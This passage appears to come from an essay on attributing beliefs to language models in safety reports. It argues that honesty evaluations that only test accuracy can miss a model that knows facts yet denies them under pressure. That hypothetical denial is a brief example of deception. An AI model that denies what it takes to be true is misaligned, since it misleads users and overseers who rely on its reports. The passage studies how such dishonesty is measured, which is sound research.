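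That description is accurate, and a safety report should include it, but it covers only the answers researchers have already seen. Someone who says the model believes the neutral answer also predicts that it will rely on that answer in other tasks, and this prediction can be wrong. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* shows that such predictions can succeed for capable models, even on unfamiliar subjects. The critics are right that a safety team shouldn't also attribute guilt or lasting plans to the model without separate evidence.

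Avoiding talk of belief also makes honesty harder to measure. Ren and colleagues point out that developers have often treated tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as checking whether models gave accurate and factual information. A model can improve on such a test by learning more facts, even if it remains just as willing to deny them under pressure. Without some notion of what the model takes to be true, a developer could easily mistake this gain in knowledge for a gain in honesty.
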